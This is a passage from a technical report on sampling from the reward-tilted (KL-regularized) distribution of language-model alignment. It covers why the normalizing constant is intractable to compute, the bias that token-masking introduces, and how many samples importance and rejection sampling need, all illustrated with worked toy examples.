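# Intractable normalizing constants in reward-tilted sampling for language models

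## The reward-tilted distribution and its normalizing constant

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given a prompt x, an autoregressive model, the kind behind most current chatbots, writes a response y one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word). It draws each token from a distribution that depends on the prompt and on the tokens already written. The probability of the whole response is the product of these steps:

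π_ref(y | x) = π_ref(y₁ | x) × π_ref(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π_ref(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_{H−1})

Here H is the number of tokens, and π_ref is the base model, the fixed model from which alignment starts. It takes little compute to sample a response from the base model or to calculate the probability of a given response under it.

Alignment methods try to shift this distribution toward better responses, as measured by a reward function r(x, y) that scores each finished response. The score may come from a neural network trained on human comparisons, or from a program that checks whether an answer is correct. If the reward is the only objective, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on the few that tie for first place, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this well-known defect distribution collapse in *RL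 with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*.

The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the base model. For a candidate distribution π, the objective is

J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward of responses sampled from π. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), which is the average of the log-ratio under p. It is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. The temperature β > 0 sets how heavily the divergence is penalized, so a small β lets the reward dominate.

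The penalty is also useful in practice because a learned reward is reliable only on text like its training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the KL term keeps the model near such text. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, traces the objective to work on optimal control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which Ziegler and colleagues brought to language models in 2019. The objective is still widely used, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes it as central to several alignment techniques.

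### Deriving the maximizer

The objective has an exact solution. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives it with a Lagrange multiplier. Fix the prompt and treat the probability π(y | x) of each response as a separate variable, under the one constraint that the probabilities sum to 1. With a multiplier λ for the constraint, setting the derivative with respect to π(y | x) to zero gives

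r(x, y) − β [log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + 1] − λ = 0

Solving for the probability gives

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) × exp(−(λ + β)/β)

The last factor is the same for every response, so its only job is to make the total equal 1. That fixes its value at 1/Z(x), and the solution is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) = E_{π_ref}[exp(r(x, y)/β)]

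This π* is the tilted distribution, and Z(x) is its normalizing constant, also called the partition function. As the second expression for Z(x) shows, the constant is the average weight exp(r/β) of responses drawn from the base model. The objective is strictly concave in π, so π* is its only maximizer. The derivation assumes the reward has an upper bound, which keeps Z(x) finite.

A toy case with four possible responses and β = 1 shows the arithmetic.

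| Response | Base probability | Reward | Weight exp(r/β) | Product | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.146 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.815 | 0.238 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 2 | 7.39 | 1.108 | 0.323 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 3 | 20.09 | 1.004 | 0.293 |

The products sum to Z ≈ 3.43, and dividing each by Z gives the last column. Response 4, the rarest, gains the most, rising from 5% to 29%, but response 3 remains more likely because the base model favors it over response 4 by three to one. Halving the temperature to β = 0.5 squares the weights, which raises Z to about 31.1 and the probability of response 4 to 65%.

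### The constant as the best attainable score

A second derivation needs no calculus and says more. Put both terms of the objective under one logarithm:

J(π) = β Σ_y π(y | x) log[π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / π(y | x)]

By the definition of π*, the numerator inside the logarithm equals Z(x) π*(y | x). The constant Z(x) does not depend on y and the probabilities π(y | x) sum to 1, so log Z(x) comes out of the sum:

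J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Dymetman proves the identity this way, as do Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. Since KL divergence is never negative, no distribution can score above β log Z(x) on the KL-regularized objective J, and only π* reaches it. Any other sampler falls short by β times its KL divergence from π*. This shortfall is the sampler's regret relative to π*.

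In the toy case, the maximum of the objective is log 3.43 ≈ 1.232. The tilted distribution reaches it with an expected reward of 1.763 minus a penalty of 0.531. The base model has no penalty, so its objective equals its expected reward, 0.75, which is 0.482 below the maximum. A policy that always gives response 4 gets the full reward of 3 but has a penalty of −log 0.05 ≈ 2.996, so its objective is about 0.004.

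The identity also applies to models that cannot represent π* exactly, which in practice means every trained model. Within any restricted family of distributions, maximizing J is the same as minimizing KL(π ‖ π*). Dymetman therefore recommends treating the procedure as matching a target distribution, with reward maximization as a by-product. That view suits this report because it treats training and sampling as two ways to approximate the same distribution.

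### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues described the same view in terms of Bayesian inference in 2022. The base model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence the reward provides about each response, and π* is the posterior. Z(x) is then the marginal likelihood, the denominator in Bayes' rule. According to the list of contributions in Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak had the initial idea and sketched the central proof.

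Their appendix makes the analogy concrete. Suppose that every reward is zero or negative and that β = 1. Then exp(r) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as the probability that a response passes some test. Z(x) is the probability that a random response from the base model passes, and π* is the distribution of those responses given that they passed. For any π, the objective J(π) is a lower bound on log Z(x), called the evidence lower bound in statistics. The gap between J(π) and log Z(x) is the KL term in the identity above.

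The condition on the sign of the reward is not very restrictive, because adding a constant c to every reward for a prompt multiplies Z(x) by exp(c/β) and leaves π* unchanged. Subtracting 3 from each reward in the toy case turns the weights into 0.050, 0.135, 0.368 and 1, and Z becomes 0.171, so about one base response in six would pass. The size of Z(x) is therefore meaningful only once the zero point of the reward is fixed.

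The Bayesian reading mainly helps by separating two kinds of failure. A developer can choose the wrong target, for instance with a reward that misses what people want, or choose a good target and fail to sample from it. Korbak and colleagues argued that these are independent problems, and approximating Z(x) belongs to the second. They also admitted that the reading gives little guidance on practical choices such as hyperparameters. Later work has kept the Bayesian vocabulary. Fan, for example, calls π* a Gibbs posterior and treats several training methods as ways of approximating it.

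### Yes/no rewards

Many tasks come with a checker v(x, y) that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For these tasks, we can use v itself as the weight instead of the exponential. The target becomes proportional to π_ref(y | x) v(x, y), which is the base model conditioned on being correct. As Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) explain in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, the normalizing constant Z(x) is then the base model's probability of success on the prompt. If responses 3 and 4 of the toy case are the correct ones, Z = 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2, and the target gives them probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, in the same three-to-one ratio as before.

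Z(x) can be very small for hard constraints. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) asked a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, for a one-sentence story without the letter "e". Only 6 of 10,000 responses met the conditions, which gives an estimate of about 0.0006 for Z(x).

Keeping the exponential weight exp(v/β) gives a softer target that still allows wrong answers. In the toy case, the target is correct 40% of the time at β = 1, 93% at β = 0.25 and 99.98% at β = 0.1. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that it converges to the base model conditioned on a correct answer as β goes to zero. At β = 0, the KL penalty vanishes and every distribution over correct answers scores equally well, including one that always gives the same answer. Among these distributions, even a small KL penalty favors the one that preserves the base model's variety.

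### Three ways to measure distance

Judging an approximate sampler requires measuring how far its output distribution is from π*. Three measures recur in this literature, and Rohatgi and colleagues collect the definitions of all three.

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. In the toy case, π* and the base model differ most on the event "response 3 or 4", which has probability 0.616 under π* and 0.2 under the base model, so the distance is 0.416. This measure is the easiest to interpret because if a sampler is within 0.01 of π*, no type of output, harmful or otherwise, can be more than one percentage point more common under the sampler than under π*.

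KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. In the toy case, KL(π* ‖ π_ref) is 0.531 and KL(π_ref ‖ π*) is 0.482, but the difference can be much larger. Suppose a sampler q reproduces the proportions of π* among the first three responses but never produces the fourth, which is the best. Then KL(q ‖ π*) = −log(1 − 0.293) ≈ 0.347. This is below the base model's 0.482, so q has a smaller regret on J, even though the base model sometimes produces the fourth response. KL(π* ‖ q), however, is infinite. A sampler can therefore have low regret on J and still never produce some good responses.

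The χ² divergence, defined as χ²(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y)²/q(y) − 1, is sensitive to large probability ratios because it squares them. For π* against the base model it is 1.64. Suppose response 4 were ten times rarer under the base model (0.005, with the difference going to response 1) and its reward were raised to 5.30, so that the product of its base probability and exponentiated reward stayed the same. Total variation distance would rise only from 0.42 to 0.45, while KL(π* ‖ π_ref) would roughly double, to 1.16, and χ² would rise to 16.6. Coverage concerns how large these ratios can get, which determines how many samples an estimate of Z(x) needs.

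Twice the square of the total variation distance is at most the KL divergence, which is at most the χ² divergence. Together with the identity for J, the first of these inequalities implies that a sampler with regret ε on J is within √(ε/(2β)) of π* in total variation distance. This bound depends on the temperature β, so it is hard to judge a sampler from its regret without knowing β. A regret of 0.01 guarantees a distance of at most about 0.07 at β = 1, but only about 0.71 at β = 0.01, which is close to no guarantee.

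### What needs the constant and what does not

Some operations work without Z(x) because it cancels. The ratio of two responses to the same prompt is

π*(y | x) / π*(y′ | x) = [π_ref(y | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)] × exp((r(x, y) − r(x, y′))/β)

and every quantity on the right is cheap to compute. For responses 4 and 3 this gives (0.05/0.15) × e ≈ 0.91, which matches 0.293/0.323. Choosing among a handful of candidates in proportion to their weights needs only such ratios, and so does deciding whether to replace one draft with another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built a training method on the same cancellation. Ranking two samplers on one prompt also avoids the constant, since β log Z(x) drops out of the difference between their scores on J.

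Z(x) is still needed to compute the probability of a particular response under π*, to measure how far a sampler falls short of the optimum, and to compare rewards across prompts. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for π* into r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Because each prompt has its own Z(x), the log-ratio alone ranks responses to the same prompt correctly but cannot be used to compare the rewards of responses to different prompts.

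The most consequential case is generation itself. A language model writes token by token, so sampling from π* in the ordinary way requires its next-token probabilities. Rohatgi and colleagues express these through the prefix value V*, the average final weight of responses that continue a given prefix under the base model:

π*(y_h | x, y₁, …, y_{h−1}) = π_ref(y_h | x, y₁, …, y_{h−1}) × V*(x, y₁, …, y_h) / V*(x, y₁, …, y_{h−1})

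For the empty prefix, V* equals Z(x). For a longer prefix, it is the same kind of average over all possible completions of that prefix. Generating from π* therefore requires a separate normalizing constant for each candidate token.

Suppose responses 1 and 4 of the toy case begin with token A, and responses 2 and 3 with token B. The base model samples A with probability 0.55. The prefix values are 2.74 for A and 4.28 for B, so π* samples A with probability 0.55 × 2.74/3.43 ≈ 0.44. The tilt moves probability away from A even though the best response starts with it, because most continuations of A are poor, which cannot be determined from the first token or its base probability.

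The sums are quick to compute for four responses but intractable for real text. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) concludes that direct sampling from π* is therefore impossible, and that a test-time method has to approximate it from base-model samples and reward evaluations.

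## Why the constant cannot be computed exactly

The sum that defines Z(x) has one term for every possible response, which makes N^H terms for responses of H tokens from a vocabulary of N tokens. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) also gives N^H as the cost of computing log Z exactly. This computation is infeasible even for short texts. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and continuations of 40 tokens, for which the sum has about 10^188 terms.

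A sum with many terms can still be easy to compute. In one example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes H random bits, and each 1 multiplies the weight exp(r/β) by e. The sum has 2^H terms, but it factors into an average of (1 + e)/2 for each bit, so Z = ((1 + e)/2)^H.

### A long sum with a short answer

The shortcut survives some dependence between tokens. In a Markov chain, each token depends only on the one before it. Suppose also that the reward is additive, meaning that it is a sum of scores r_ij, one for each adjacent pair of tokens i and j. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, study this setting. If P_ij is the probability that token j follows token i, the base model and the reward combine into one matrix:

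G_ij = P_ij exp(r_ij/β)

Z = μ G^(H−1) 1

Here μ is the row vector of first-token probabilities and the final 1 is a column vector of ones. The matrix product includes every term of the original sum without computing each one separately.

Take two tokens, a and b. The first is a or b with equal probability, and each later token repeats the previous one with probability 0.8. Every b after the first position doubles the weight (a reward of log 2 at β = 1). The rows of G are then (0.8, 0.4) and (0.2, 1.6). Starting from the end of the response and multiplying by G once per token gives the average weight still to come after each token:

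| Tokens still to come | After a | After b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 3.12 |
| 3 | 2.592 | 5.328 |

For responses of three tokens, Z = 0.5 × 1.68 + 0.5 × 3.12 = 2.4, and summing over all eight responses gives the same total. For 40 tokens there are about 1.1 trillion responses, but the matrix method takes only 39 rounds of four multiplications. The method works because the last token contains everything about the past that matters for the future, so each position needs only two numbers.

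The table also gives an exact sampler for the tilted distribution. The first token is *a* with probability 0.5 × 1.68/2.4 = 0.35. The probability of moving from *a* to *b* is 0.4 × 1.8/1.68 ≈ 0.43 at the second token and 0.4 × 1/1.2 ≈ 0.33 at the third, compared with 0.2 at both positions in the base model. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that the tilted distribution is always a Markov chain of this kind, with transition probabilities that vary by position.

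A language model with a limited context window is a Markov chain too, but its state is the whole context. With a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens, a window of just two tokens already has 2.5 billion states, and current models read many thousands of tokens. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) avoids this problem by approximating the language model's future behavior with a hidden Markov model, which has a bounded hidden state. Calculations on the hidden Markov model are fast and exact, but the results are only approximate for the language model.

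The constant is easy to compute exactly only when both the model and the reward are simple. In *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025) trace the difficulty to a lack of structure in either one. For the model, their example is the probability that a text of a given length ends in the word "love". If the tokens are independent, this probability can be read off directly, but an autoregressive model requires a sum over every possible preceding text. For the reward, a neural checker generally has to process a whole text to score it, and the problem remains intractable even if the checker is a single neuron.

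### The hardness proof

Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that a general shortcut for computing Z is unlikely to exist. They reduce #SAT, a standard counting problem, to the computation of Z. #SAT is the problem of counting the true/false assignments to m variables that satisfy a logical formula. The formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, and each clause consists of alternatives joined by "or".

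#SAT is complete for the class #P, which contains the problems of counting solutions that are easy to check one by one. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in #P. Such a method would in particular reveal whether a formula has any solution at all, so it would prove P = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

Given a formula, Pachet and Roy build an autoregressive model with five tokens: 0, 1, two fillers and an end token.

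1. For the first m tokens, the model writes 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. Every string of m bits therefore has probability 2^(−m) and encodes one assignment.
2. At position m + 1, the model checks the formula against the bits it has written. If they satisfy it, the model writes the end token with probability 1.
3. If they do not, it writes one of the two fillers with probability 1/2 each, and the end token after that.

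Every next-token probability is cheap to compute, because checking one assignment against a formula is quick. Now condition the model on a response of exactly m + 1 tokens, counting the end token. The weight is 1 for responses of that length and 0 for all others, so the normalizing constant is the total probability of the satisfying assignments:

Z = (number of satisfying assignments) / 2^m

Multiplying Z by 2^m gives the number of satisfying assignments, so computing Z exactly is #P-hard. For example, the formula "(v₁ or v₂ or v₃) and (not v₁ or not v₂)" has three variables and therefore eight possible assignments. Six of them satisfy the second clause, and one of those six, with all variables false, fails the first. That leaves five satisfying assignments, so Z = 5/8.

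One filler would be enough for this proof. The second is needed for a related result, that finding the most probable complete response is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as deciding whether a formula has a solution. The two fillers split the probability of each failed assignment in half, so the most probable complete response encodes a solution whenever one exists.

The argument also applies to the exponential weights of the previous section. If responses of the required length get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, setting β = 1/log 2 makes the weights 2 and 1. Then Z = 1 + (number of satisfying assignments)/2^m, so computing Z exactly still gives the count. The formula can also be in the reward instead of the model. If the base model writes m fair bits and the reward is 1 when they satisfy the formula and 0 otherwise, Z is the same. Z can therefore be hard to compute exactly even when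 either the model or the reward is trivial.

### Exact and worst-case

The theorem covers methods that must return the exact constant for every model in a broad class. Hardness in this sense concerns how the required computation grows with the input, so Pachet and Roy include the model's description in the input. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the constant is hard to compute for one fixed model and one ordinary prompt. Pachet and Roy connect their results to language models producing lines that are one syllable off when the target is twelve. The link is plausible, but the theorem concerns worst-case formulas, which ordinary lines of verse need not resemble, and a model can also miscount syllables for other reasons.

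How hard it is to approximate Z, rather than compute it exactly, depends on the weights. With the weights 1 and 2 above, Z lies between 1 and 2, and the average weight of 10,000 base responses is typically within 0.005 of it. That is far too coarse to count the solutions of a large formula, but a relative error of half a percent would be accurate enough for most uses of Z. With weights 0 and 1, computing an estimate that is within a factor of two for every formula is NP-hard, because the estimate must be zero when the formula has no solution and positive when it has one.

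Other lower bounds do not depend on unproved assumptions about P and NP. Suppose the base model writes H random bits and the reward accepts a single secret string. A procedure that can only score finished responses has to try about half of all 2^H strings on average to find it. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of reward evaluations that also applies to approximate sampling. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) shows that without guidance on partial responses, the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of reasoning steps. These are also worst cases. A real reward usually gives some indication of which partial responses are promising, and a real base model's outputs are seldom uniformly random.

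The theorem also does not rule out exact sampling. With a yes/no reward, we can sample exactly from the target without knowing Z by drawing base responses until one passes. Each sample takes 1/Z attempts on average, or roughly 1,700 for the one-sentence story without the letter "e".

### A constant for every prefix

By the rule given earlier, π* picks each token with its base probability times a ratio of prefix values: V* with the new token, divided by V* without it. The rule follows from how often responses from π* begin with a given prefix. Add up π*(y | x) over all completions of the prefix. The base probability of a response is the probability of its prefix times the probability of the rest, and V* is the average weight over the completions, so the sum becomes

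π*(y₁, …, y_h | x) = π_ref(y₁, …, y_h | x) × V*(x, y₁, …, y_h) / Z(x)

Dividing this by the same expression for the prefix one token shorter gives the rule. Z(x) cancels, but a constant of the same kind takes its place. The value of the shorter prefix is an average over all possible next tokens a:

V*(x, y₁, …, y_{h−1}) = Σ_a π_ref(a | x, y₁, …, y_{h−1}) × V*(x, y₁, …, y_{h−1}, a)

This is the number that makes the next-token probabilities sum to 1, and every prefix has its own.

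Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024) prove in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* that any distribution over finite texts can be written as a product of next-token probabilities, so the tilted distribution has the same form as an ordinary language model. However, finding those probabilities takes too much computation. Blondel and colleagues describe the conversion from rewards to next-token probabilities as a recursion that starts at the ends of all possible responses and works back to the prompt. The opposite conversion, from next-token scores to rewards, can run in parallel because its steps don't depend on one another.

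Deng and colleagues could compute the exact probabilities for the final token because only 50,096 candidates need scoring there. One position earlier, there are 2.5 billion two-token endings. Over a whole 40-token text, exact generation needs a prefix value for each candidate at each position, about two million values, and most of them are averages over too many continuations to enumerate. In practice, samplers have to use estimates of V*, which are often learned.

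The three-variable formula shows that this difficulty is inherent in the problem. Three of its five solutions begin with 0, so under exact conditioning the first token is 0 with probability 3/5, compared with 1/2 under the base model. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) gives the general form, in which each next-token probability is a ratio of two solution counts, and builds on the classical link between approximate counting and approximate sampling. Multiplying these probabilities along any solution gives the inverse of the number of solutions. For 010, the product is 3/5 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/5. Anyone who could compute the exact next-token probabilities of π* could therefore count the solutions of any satisfiable formula, so these probabilities are as hard to compute as Z.

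Some conditions, such as requiring a text to begin with certain words, avoid this problem because the model can start from those words. If the text must end with certain words, the probability of every earlier token depends on how likely the model is to reach that ending. Pachet and Roy point out that filling a gap in the middle of a text combines the two conditions, and that the words after the gap make it hard.

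### The bias of renormalizing token by token

A common shortcut is to look only one token ahead. At each step, the sampler removes the tokens that would break a rule and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1. Every output then obeys the rule, but the outputs occur in the wrong proportions.

Suppose that a response has two tokens. The first is a with probability 0.9 or b with probability 0.1. The second is good or bad, and it is good with probability 0.01 after a and 0.9 after b. Only responses with a good second token count as successes. These two probabilities of success are the prefix values, so

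Z = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.099

Under exact conditioning, the first token is *a* with probability 0.009/0.099 ≈ 0.09. The shortcut removes neither token at the first step, because both *a* and *b* have a good continuation, so *a* keeps its probability of 0.9. At the second step it removes the bad token, which guarantees success but cannot change the first choice. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.81.

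The source of the error is visible in a formula. Let A_h be the share of the base model's probability that survives the removal at step h. Token-by-token renormalization gives a permitted response y the probability

π_ref(y | x) / (A₁ × A₂ × … × A_H)

whereas exact conditioning divides by Z(x). The shortcut thus replaces one constant with a product that differs from response to response. The response that starts with a gets its base probability multiplied by 100, because only 1% survived at the second step, and the one that starts with b gets a factor of 1.11. The largest boost goes to responses that the base model was about to spoil.

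Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that the shortcut is exact at a given step only if all permitted tokens have the same prefix value. They also prove that if the largest of these values is Γ times the smallest, the KL divergence from the shortcut's next-token distribution to the exact one is at most log Γ. In the example, Γ = 90, so the bound is 4.5, while the true divergence is 1.84. Their corresponding limit on total variation distance, √(log Γ / 2), is informative only for Γ below about 7.4, because that distance cannot exceed 1. The bound is therefore useful when a rule is about equally easy to satisfy after every permitted token.

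The main use of the shortcut is grammar-constrained decoding, which forces a model to write valid JSON, database queries or program code. A parser follows the text and masks every token that would make a valid completion impossible. *GrammarRL* (2026) points out that a permitted token guarantees only that some valid completion exists, however improbable. Masking therefore uses only whether each prefix value is zero and ignores its size.

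*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with strings of five random bits. The grammar allows all 16 strings that start with 1, but only 00000 if the first bit is 0. Exact conditioning gives each of these 17 valid strings a probability of 1/17. With masking, the first bit is 0 half the time and the remaining bits must then also be 0, so 00000 gets a probability of 1/2.

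They also measured the bias on a real model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, with 14 grammars for short formulas about binary numbers. The KL divergence from the exact conditional distribution to the masked one ranged from 0.006 to 0.522 and averaged about 0.16. The distortion evidently depends on the grammar and is negligible for some. These figures are probably too low, because Özgü and colleagues compared the distributions only on valid outputs that appeared among 1,000 unconstrained samples. The comparison therefore omits any probability that masking puts on other valid outputs, which the model rarely generates without constraints.

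A small learned estimate of the chance that the finished text will be valid, based on the parser's state and the candidate token, lowered the average to about 0.04. On four database queries, a version of the correction reduced the divergence for three but raised it from 0.251 to 0.375 for the fourth, the only one that had to combine several tables.

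## Estimating the constant from base-model samples

Since Z(x) is the average weight of base-model responses, it can be estimated without summing over all of them. Draw n responses y₁, …, y_n from the base model, score each one and average the weights:

Ẑ(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(r(x, yᵢ)/β)

Each term has expected value Z(x), so the estimate is unbiased for every n. In the toy case with four responses, a single weight has mean 3.43 and standard deviation 4.40. The average of 100 weights therefore has a standard error of 0.44, or 13% of Z.

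The formula omits base probabilities because more likely responses already appear more often in the sample. *RLHF in an SFT Way* (2025) estimates Z from a batch of base-model responses during training, but its printed formula also multiplies each weight by π_ref(y | x), which counts the base probability twice. In the toy case, such an estimate would average 0.71 instead of 3.43.

Many uses need log Z, and the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too low on average. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality

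E[log Ẑ] ≤ log E[Ẑ] = log Z

With one sample from the toy case, log Ẑ is the reward, which averages 0.75, while log Z is 1.232. Two samples raise the average to 0.92. For large n, the average is below log Z by about χ²(π* ‖ π_ref)/(2n), or 0.008 at n = 100. Measuring a sampler's regret on J against β log Ẑ therefore underestimates the regret on average.

### Rare responses carry most of the sum

The estimate depends only on the rewards of the sampled responses. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) point out in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that Z is the moment generating function of the base model's reward distribution, evaluated at 1/β. They conclude that a right tail makes Z hard to estimate, because exponentiation gives rare high rewards very large weights.

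Normally distributed rewards show how quickly this becomes a problem. If rewards under the base model follow N(0, 1), multiplying their density by the weight gives

exp(−r²/2) × exp(r/β) = exp(1/(2β²)) × exp(−(r − 1/β)²/2)

The first factor on the right is Z. The second is a normal curve centered on 1/β, so rewards under π* follow N(1/β, 1). The KL divergence from π* to the base model is the average of r/β under π* minus log Z, which is 1/β² − 1/(2β²) = 1/(2β²). The relative second moment of the weights (their mean square divided by Z²) is exp(1/β²). This ratio equals 1 + χ²(π* ‖ π_ref) and determines the variance of Ẑ.

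| β | KL(π* ‖ π_ref) in nats | Z = exp(KL) | Relative second moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 2.72 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.39 | 54.6 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 2,981 | 8.9 million |
| 0.1 | 50 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

Z equals exp(KL) here only because the rewards average zero.

At β = 0.25, half of Z comes from responses with a reward above 4, which the base model produces about once in 31,600 draws. Responses with a reward above 3.09 contribute 82% of Z, but only about one in a thousand draws produces one, so 37% of samples of 1,000 responses contain none. In those samples, the estimate averages 18% of the true value. Ẑ is still unbiased because other samples occasionally give large overestimates, but most developers would never see one.

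Z can be harder to estimate for real rewards than for rewards that follow a single normal distribution. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) models the rewards for a prompt as a mixture of two normal distributions. Tilting shifts the mean of each by its variance divided by β, and as β falls, the wider component comes to account for most of Z. Suppose 99% of responses have rewards from N(0, 1) and the other 1% have rewards with the same mean but a standard deviation of 2. At β = 0.5, that 1% contributes 80% of Z.

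### How many samples are enough

Importance sampling averages weighted samples from one distribution, the proposal, to learn about another, the target. Here the proposal is the base model, π_ref, and the target is the reward-tilted distribution, π*. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved that this requires roughly exp(KL(π* ‖ π_ref)) samples.

Write L for this KL divergence and ℓ(y) for log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), whose average under π* is L. With n = exp(L + t) samples, for t ≥ 0, the theorem gives

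E|Ẑ/Z − 1| ≤ exp(−t/4) + 2 √P(ℓ > L + t/2)

With only n = exp(L − t) samples, the probability that Ẑ reaches (1 − δ)Z is at most

exp(−t/2) + P(ℓ ≤ L − t/2)/(1 − δ)

Both probabilities on the right are over responses drawn from π*. The theorem also covers estimates of other averages under π*. The lower bound uses the constant function 1, whose importance-sampling estimate is exactly Ẑ/Z, so estimating the normalizing constant is the worst case in the proof.

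For normal rewards at β = 0.1, L is 50 and ℓ has a standard deviation of 10. The second bound then implies that with e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 samples, Ẑ has less than a 5% chance of reaching half of Z.

The threshold of roughly exp(L) samples is sharp only on a logarithmic scale, and the spread of ℓ blurs it. At β = 0.25 that spread is 4, so the transition runs from about e⁴ = 55 samples to e¹² = 163,000. A set of exp(L) = 2,981 samples would contain, on average, one response with a reward above 3.4, and such responses account for 73% of Z. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) closes the gap between the two halves of the theorem with a single necessary and sufficient condition.

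An older criterion uses the variance. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) reviews bounds that guarantee accuracy when the sample size n is much larger than the relative second moment. By this criterion, Matrenok and colleagues estimate that β = 0.1 requires e¹⁰⁰ samples per prompt, which they round to 10⁴⁰. The KL threshold is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, which is also infeasible. The choice of criterion matters more in less extreme cases. Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that the variance often overstates the required sample size, since it can be dominated by outcomes too rare to affect a typical estimate. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) adds that exp(KL) remains the relevant scale even when the second moment is infinite.

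A poor estimate is hard to detect from the sample alone. Chatterjee and Diaconis caution against judging convergence by the variance of the observed weights, because the weights also vary little when the sample has missed the rare high-reward responses.

When a yes/no reward is used directly as the weight, every successful response has the same ratio of target to base probability, 1/Z, so the KL and variance criteria agree. For the one-sentence story without the letter "e", both give about 1,700 samples, which would contain one success on average. The six successes in 10,000 responses determine Z only to within about 40%, and reducing the error to 10% would take around 170,000 responses.

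### Rejection sampling

If the reward has a known upper bound r_max, rejection sampling can draw exact samples from π* without estimating Z. It draws a response from the base model and keeps it with probability exp((r(x, y) − r_max)/β). Otherwise, it discards the response and tries again. The chance of drawing and keeping a particular y is proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), so the kept responses follow π*.

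In the toy case, about one base-model response in six passes, so a sample takes 5.9 draws on average. In general, the average number of draws is exp(r_max/β)/Z. If some response attains r_max, this number equals the largest ratio of target to base probability. At β = 0.25, setting the bound r_max too high by 1 multiplies the average number of draws by 55. The exact method doesn't apply to normally distributed rewards because they have no upper bound.

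Rohatgi and colleagues analyze a variant by Foster and colleagues that estimates Z first. It requires a tolerance δ and a number M that is at least four times the largest ratio.

1. Draw 4M log(4/δ) responses and compute Ẑ.
2. Draw up to the same number of new responses, keeping each with probability exp(r/β)/(MẐ), capped at 1. Return the first one kept.
3. If none is kept, return an ordinary base-model response.

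The output is within δ of π* in total variation distance. A rough Ẑ is good enough because an error in it multiplies all acceptance probabilities by the same factor, which leaves their proportions unchanged as long as none reaches the cap. The number of draws therefore grows only with log(1/δ), but it can still be large. In the toy case, δ = 0.01 allows for up to about 1,120 draws, compared with an average of 5.9 when r_max is known.

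Without information about partial responses, no method can do much better in the worst case. For any C up to 2^H, Rohatgi and colleagues take a base model that writes random bits, then assign reward 1 to a random set containing a fraction 10/C of the strings and reward 0 to the rest. At β = 1/log C, the target puts about 91% of its probability on the rewarded strings, and no ratio exceeds C. A method that scores at most C/40 responses has at most a one-in-four chance, on average, of finding a rewarded string. If it finds none, it can't distinguish this problem from one with no reward anywhere. Sampling accurately therefore takes a number of reward evaluations proportional to C. Rejection sampling matches this up to logarithmic factors.

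### Measures of coverage

These requirements all depend on how well the base model covers the target. Worst-case coverage is the largest ratio π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over whole responses. Average coverage is the mean of the same ratio under π*, which equals the relative second moment. Token-level coverage is the largest ratio of π*'s next-token probability to the base model's, over all prefixes and tokens.

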